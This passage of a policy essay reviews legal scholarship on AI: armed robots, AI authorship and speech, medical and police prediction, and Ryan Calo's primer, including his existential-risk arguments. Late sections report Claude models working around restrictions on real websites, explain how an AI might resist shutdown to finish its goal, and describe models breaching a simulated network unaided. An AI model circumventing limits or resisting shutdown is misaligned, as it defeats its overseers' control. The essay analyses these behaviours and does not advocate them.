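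The county also has no access to the middle steps. Its staff can't inspect how the developer cleaned the data, and they may not know whether their test cases were already in the training text. Lehr and Ohm's list still provides useful questions, but another company would have to answer them. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to businesses that build on the models. The county would still have to define "risk" for itself and test the model on its own cases.

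### Armed robots and spring guns

A spring gun is a trap that fires when somebody opens a door or touches a wire, whether that person is a burglar, a child or a firefighter. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the best-known American case, an Iowa couple rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse, and it badly injured the leg of a man who had come to take old bottles and jars. He won $30,000. Three years later the Supreme Court of California ruled against a man whose trap had shot a teenager, and called such devices "without mercy or discretion".

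Elizabeth Joh asks whether courts should treat an armed security robot as a modern spring gun, a trap that fires on all intruders alike. According to Chander, Joh thinks they should not, because a robot can distinguish between people. It could recognise a child, give a warning or call the police. But this ability creates a new problem, because someone has to decide how the robot will tell a threat from a visitor, and the robot may do so in a biased way. Joh concludes that replacing people with machines raises questions that "may not easily fit into existing analogies".

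Her distinction answers only one of the objections to spring guns. The man in the Iowa case had pleaded guilty to larceny and still won, because the law does not let owners use deadly force merely to protect property, whether in person or through a device. Owners therefore could not use a robot to shoot thieves for that purpose, even if it identified them perfectly. Self-defence is also hard to apply to a robot, because it has no life of its own to protect, though it might protect a bystander.

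In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by detonating a pound of C4 explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. An officer controlled the robot remotely and it made no decisions, so the ordinary law on police shootings could apply. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) calls armed police robots "rare but not unprecedented" and notes that police abroad have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs.

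The rules on such robots are patchy. The Constitution requires police to use only reasonable force, whatever the weapon. Since 2022, California has also required police to get a local elected body's approval for their policies on military equipment, including remotely controlled ground vehicles. San Francisco's supervisors voted under this law in November 2022 to let police kill with robots as a last resort, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. North Dakota forbids lethal weapons on police drones, but the ban doesn't cover robots on the ground.

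An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2022) proposed a much stricter rule, under which police robots could not carry weapons for use against people or apply any force to them, even "pushing, nudging, or pressing". Bomb-disposal robots would stay legal. The rule would be easy to apply, but it would have barred the Dallas police from using a robot to kill the gunman who had killed five officers, and some voters would want an exception for that.

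General law on injuries and crime covers private robots, as Dickinson would prefer, and some specific statutes fit them badly. California makes it a felony to set a booby trap, defined as a concealed or camouflaged device that an unsuspecting person triggers. An armed robot rolling openly around a car park would probably not meet that definition. Its owner could still be charged with assault or homicide, but only after the robot had hurt someone.

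### Authors and speakers

Kaminski thinks that the law plays "a significant role in shaping its own disruption", though people often describe technology as an outside force that disrupts the law. In her view, a feature of a technology causes trouble only if legal rules have made that feature matter. She tests the idea on works that AI systems produce, which raise different problems in copyright law and free speech law.

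Copyright in a work goes first to its author, so a work with no human author poses a problem for copyright law. The First Amendment's protection of speech doesn't depend on authorship in the same way, because courts have used it to protect people who want to hear or read something as well as those who want to say it. A poem with no human author might therefore have no copyright owner and still be protected from a government ban.

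A court has since answered the copyright question. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author the work "in the first instance", as IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* recounts. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which left the ruling in place.

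The appeals court's reasoning fits Kaminski's account well. Copyright usually lasts for a number of years after the author's death, heirs can inherit it, and an owner must sign to transfer it. A machine doesn't die, have heirs or sign contracts, but this matters only because Congress wrote the statute around people. The court did not decide how much human help would be enough for copyright, because it found that Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author himself.

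That omission may matter more than the ruling. Blaszczyk expects the human-authorship rule to be "practically symbolic", since works made with AI's help can still get protection if the human contribution is more than trivial. He regards the idea that copyright is devoted to human creators as a myth that hides corporate interests. The rule does exclude some works, because the Copyright Office has said that typing a prompt is not enough by itself, but a company can seek protection by having an employee edit the result.

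Free speech law is less settled. A mother sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

Several scholars would deny or limit protection for AI outputs. *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) argues that a model has no intent to communicate, so its output has no speaker and isn't speech, and users have little or no right to receive it. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) places AI outputs in categories that the First Amendment protects less strongly. The first argument is weakest where it infers limits on listeners' rights from the lack of a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court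 protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it, and it relied on the readers' rights, not the publishers'. But those publishers were people who intended to communicate, so the case doesn't settle whether users have a right to receive a machine's output.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether copyright's approach could be a model for free speech. It imagines Thaler telling an AI system to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI, and letting it choose the targets, words and images. If a state banned such campaigns, a court could ask how much a human had contributed to the expression, as the Copyright Office does. Kaminski's paper gives a reason for caution about borrowing this test. Copyright law uses authorship to decide who gets a monopoly, whereas free speech law is meant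 to restrain the government, so a test that works for copyright may be too strict for free speech. Kaminski and Jones's later *Constructing AI Speech* (2023) urges policymakers to start from the values they want to protect rather than from the technology.

### Doctors, police and employers

Jane Bambauer suggests that regulators treat medical AI more like a doctor, which would change when the checks happen. Regulators review a device before a company sells it, while a doctor qualifies, works under supervision at first, and then answers to patients and a licensing board. Utah began something close to this in January 2026, when it let a system from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to check its early decisions for each class of drug. The comparison is weakest on scale, because a faulty program can make the same mistake everywhere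 at once, while a bad doctor harms only his own patients.

I. Glenn Cohen and Harry Graver think medicine and policing can learn from each other's experience with prediction. They warn about overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its data and so looks more accurate than it will be in practice. They also doubt that medical schools prepare doctors to use such models, or to tell a patient that an algorithm chose a treatment after examining 10,000 variables. Police predictions are harder to check, because a forecast can change where officers look and therefore what they find. Chicago used a program to list people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The research institute RAND studied an early version and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

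Nancy Leong writes that technology can filter, change or amplify bias at work. For example, passengers' prejudice can lower an Uber driver's ratings, and she suggests that making passengers justify a low score might reduce the effect. She also mentions software that hides names and faces on LinkedIn profiles. As Chander points out, employers could always have asked for résumés without names. They rarely did, so the obstacle may be unwillingness more than technology. Hiding a name still leaves clues such as an address or a school.

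Leong is more persuasive on evidence, because digital transactions leave a trail that may make discrimination easier to identify. Derek Mobley is suing Workday for discrimination and says employers using its screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty. Their lawyers can now ask how the software scored thousands of people, which they could hardly have done with thousands of separate hiring managers.

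## Ryan Calo's primer on AI policy

Most of the symposium's papers on AI address one problem each, but Ryan Calo wrote a guide to all of these problems for newcomers, including officials, investors and students. He posted a draft online in August 2017, the *UC Davis Law Review* published the essay that December, and a Bologna law journal reprinted it in November 2018. Calo wanted to describe each problem "without prejudging the policy outcome", so he raises many questions and answers few, though he does take a side on whether AI could end humanity.

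Calo chose the word "policy" over "ethics" and "governance." Ethics has no hard means of enforcement, and people can defend very different things in its name, since "both Kant and Bentham get to say 'should.'" A company that abandons its own ethical code faces no set penalty, so the few companies that dominate AI will prefer codes to binding rules. Codes can also restrain competition. In the 1970s the Justice Department sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a "canon of ethics" that prohibited certain bidding practices.

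The word "governance" worries Calo because scholars who use it often assume that authority will or should pass from the state to others, which in AI would mostly mean industry. Policy allows for new laws without requiring them, and it has some finality once officials adopt it. In 2017, Calo thought general laws on AI might be premature but planning was not. Using the word "policy" does not prevent industry influence, as Starship's success with state legislatures shows.

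### Five areas of policy

Calo's category of justice and equity covers both products that work badly for some people, such as a camera that wrongly told a Taiwanese-American blogger she was blinking, and systems that help decide how long someone stays in prison. Making such a system more transparent or less biased can make it less accurate. Accuracy is also part of fairness, since nobody would accept a die roll as a fair way to set a sentence, even if it were open and unbiased. It is hard to say which of these trade-offs the public would recognise as legitimate.

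On the use of force, Calo reports an international consensus that people should keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill, but no agreement on what that requires. It might be enough for a person to monitor the weapon, or a person might have to choose each target. He also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's concern that armies will keep a soldier involved mainly to have someone to blame.

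Safety and certification concerns how safe a machine has to be. Calo thinks "safer than humans", the standard members of Congress had argued for with driverless cars, is inadequate because it doesn't specify which humans or what conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary drivers kill ten people per billion miles, drivers whose cars brake automatically kill six, and driverless cars kill eight. The driverless cars are safer than ordinary drivers but more dangerous than drivers with automatic braking, a simpler technology.

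The eight is also an average. If the cars do much worse in snow, a regulator might approve them for Arizona but not for Minnesota. Someone also has to decide how large the margin should be before the state allows the cars or encourages people to buy them. Engineers can measure these rates, but they can't settle which comparison ought to count. Calo then asks whether the government, an independent body or the manufacturer should do the testing, which was partly what the quarrel over Tesla's crash figures was about.

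Calo pairs privacy with power because data about people gives its holder power over them and over competitors. Machine learning generally improves with more data, and he put the number of institutions with vastly more of it than anyone else at "fewer than a human has fingers". A start-up needs some of that data to compete with one of these institutions, and a researcher needs it to check the institution's system for bias. The institution can refuse by saying that sharing would expose its customers. This may well be true, but refusing also preserves its lead and prevents anyone else from analysing the records. A loosely worded privacy principle in an industry code would help to justify the refusal.

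Calo wants to solve this while protecting privacy. He points to techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out one person's record, and asks how to get companies to use them. Privacy and outside research came into conflict in 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform, citing its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. A commission official replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for research in the public interest.

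AI can also infer intimate facts from records that look harmless. American courts had long held that people lose constitutional protection for much of the information they give to a third party, such as a phone company. When Calo wrote, the Supreme Court was considering in *Carpenter v. United States* whether police could demand past phone location records without a warrant. It ruled 5–4 in June 2018 that they generally need one.

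The ruling limits what police can demand from phone companies, but it didn't address what they can buy. In *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025), the journalist Justin Hendrix raised this problem with Calo, citing a news report that immigration authorities were spending money on phone location data and facial recognition. Calo called *Carpenter* encouraging in Future Knowledge's *Law and Technology*, a recorded conversation, but he told Hendrix that the effects of giving police so much surveillance equipment would outlast any change in political mood.

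The last area is work and taxation. Calo reports the usual disagreement over whether new jobs will replace those lost to AI. The tax authorities once pointed out that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns," and Calo asks how governments would pay for their services if wages and income tax revenue shrank.

### Expertise in government

Calo adds four questions that apply across these areas. The first is what AI governments should fund and buy, since as large customers they can insist on privacy and security. The second is whether laws on trade secrets and computer misuse should be able to stop outsiders from testing a system. He also asks how officials can form an accurate picture of AI after decades of films about dangerous robots, and which part of government should hold the expertise, a subject he has often returned to.

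In his *Keynote Address* at a Seattle University symposium in 2018, Calo gave an example of a government agency without enough technical expertise. Congress wanted to know whether faulty software was making Toyotas accelerate suddenly. The Department of Transportation couldn't tell and had to ask NASA, which spent months on tests before finding that software probably wasn't the cause. That year Calo (2018), in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, advised a California state commission to create a standalone body of experts that would help legislatures, courts and agencies but make no rules, at least at first. He argued that hiring separate experts for every agency would cost too much.

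Calo had worked on Senator Maria Cantwell's bill for an advisory committee in the Department of Commerce, and legislation that took effect in January 2021 created a committee of that kind. Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go much further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

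None had become law by 4 December. All three would leave stronger state laws in force, which fits Calo's view in UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026) that states should serve as laboratories for AI law. A regulator that decides on releases would need its own experts from the first day, and would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.

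Calo's book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025), advises officials and scholars to first define the technology and what is new about it, then work out its effects on people, measure the law against a stated view of what it ought to achieve, and finally look for someone with the power to act. Nevada's early law on driverless cars shows why definitions come first. It followed Google's car so closely that it covered any computer doing a driver's job, including self-parking and cruise control in luxury cars. The state had to start again within a year.

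He also wants the government to revive technology assessment. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress expert advice from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in the 1990s. Gervais (2026), in *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law*, praises the book's care with definitions but thinks readers may want more about power and inequality.

### Could AI end humanity?

Calo ends the primer by asking whether AI is an existential threat, a danger that could end humanity, because tax policy would hardly matter if it were. He says it is not one "in anything like the foreseeable future". He is mainly answering *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines may come to far exceed human intelligence and endanger their makers.

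Calo saw no technical path to such a machine. People could build a computer to beat anyone at chess, but he found nothing in the research that pointed towards the full intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He said the warnings came almost entirely from people who had never worked in the field, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the computer scientist Stuart Russell was an exception.

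That description of the people who are worried is no longer fair. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed too, as Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* recounts. Their signatures don't prove that the danger is real, and other leading researchers disagree.

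The technical claim has also held up poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins, with some help from specialised ones. AFP reported in October that an engineer had used a general-purpose model from the same family to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

AI systems still fall short of people in some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. But systems with broad abilities now exist, so Calo's case can't depend on there being no path to building them.

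Calo next argues that even a superintelligent machine would have no reason to seek world domination unless someone programmed it to. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that computers do not have testosterone. This is a good reply to films about angry machines, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on anger. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A machine might therefore resist being shut down simply because it couldn't finish its task afterwards.

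Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. So a system can overstep its limits without anyone telling it to. The incidents don't show a model seeking power or trying to survive, and Anthropic called their impact minimal.

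Calo suggested to Future Knowledge that courts might hold developers of such agents to a standard of reasonable care rather than strict liability, if the agents have adequate safeguards and benefit society broadly. Taking over people's unpaid paperwork would be one such benefit.

A machine could also cause a disaster by accident. In Bostrom's example, an enormously powerful system assigned to make paperclips destroys the earth while mining for materials. Calo accepts that people can give AI goals with unintended consequences, but he finds it unlikely that a system primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal would also be advanced enough to defeat humanity.

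Bostrom would deny that such a system is primitive. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine might fully understand that its makers never wanted so many paperclips and still have no reason to stop.

This shows at most that the combination is possible, whereas Calo claimed that it is unlikely. Judging his claim requires knowing which goals training produces. Today's language models learn from human writing and usually interpret requests sensibly, so the description of a literal-minded genius fits them poorly.

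One of Calo's examples supports Bostrom's argument. In the 2018 keynote, Calo imagined a hybrid car whose makers tell it to save fuel by experimenting, while obeying traffic laws and protecting passengers and pedestrians. The car finds that it does better if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine at night and poisons everyone in the house, a possibility the engineers never considered. The example resembles the paperclip story on the scale of one household. The car lacks the power to do worse, but nothing in the example suggests that a more capable car would have a better goal.

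Calo finds deliberate misuse more worrying. He imagines attackers using AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets or incite violence. He says the path from there to extinction is "narrow, and for now the stuff of graphic novels".

The attacks have become more plausible. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The models ran without safeguards and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration that a system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

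Neither result shows that anyone could use AI to kill everybody. An attacker would still have to turn a molecule on a list into a weapon, or a stolen password into control of something deadly, and then reach people all over the world. Calo may still be right to use the word "narrow" about extinction. The hacking results also support his warning elsewhere in the primer that AI would change both attack and defence in cybersecurity.

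### The distraction claim

Calo considers opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on extinction. Attention and research money spent on a remote danger can't go to harms that AI is already causing. He accepts that even a remote chance of extinction deserves some thought, so the disagreement is about how much.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The participants then rated what AI might do.

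The catastrophic headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second study, as Calo's argument would predict, people's rating of how significant those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third study did not reproduce it.

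These experiments measured public opinion, however, whereas Calo was worried about policymakers and research funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Survey respondents can also worry about every issue at once, but a legislature has time for only a limited number of bills.

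Swoboda and colleagues did look at politicians, and found little sign that extreme risks had distracted them from other harms. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But a year later he signed SB 53, a later bill on such risks, and the three federal proposals of December 2026 all deal with dangerous models. Lawmakers have become more interested in severe risks. It is harder to tell whether this kept them from passing laws on other harms, because nobody knows which bills would have passed otherwise.

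Calo has since become more suspicious of the people who give the warnings. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director Assures AI is Not as Powerful or Threatening as it Seems* (2023) summarises his view that companies exaggerate AI's power to make it seem important and protect their business models. In an opinion piece for Undark, Calo argued that such warnings mainly raise the standing of AI insiders and invite the lenient rules they prefer.

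That explanation doesn't fit Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could criticise technology companies freely. It doesn't fit the MONITOR Act either, since having to get approval before a release is not an easy rule. Any of the three federal proposals would also need the kind of government experts Calo has called for since 2014, and those experts could examine ordinary harms as well as extreme ones.
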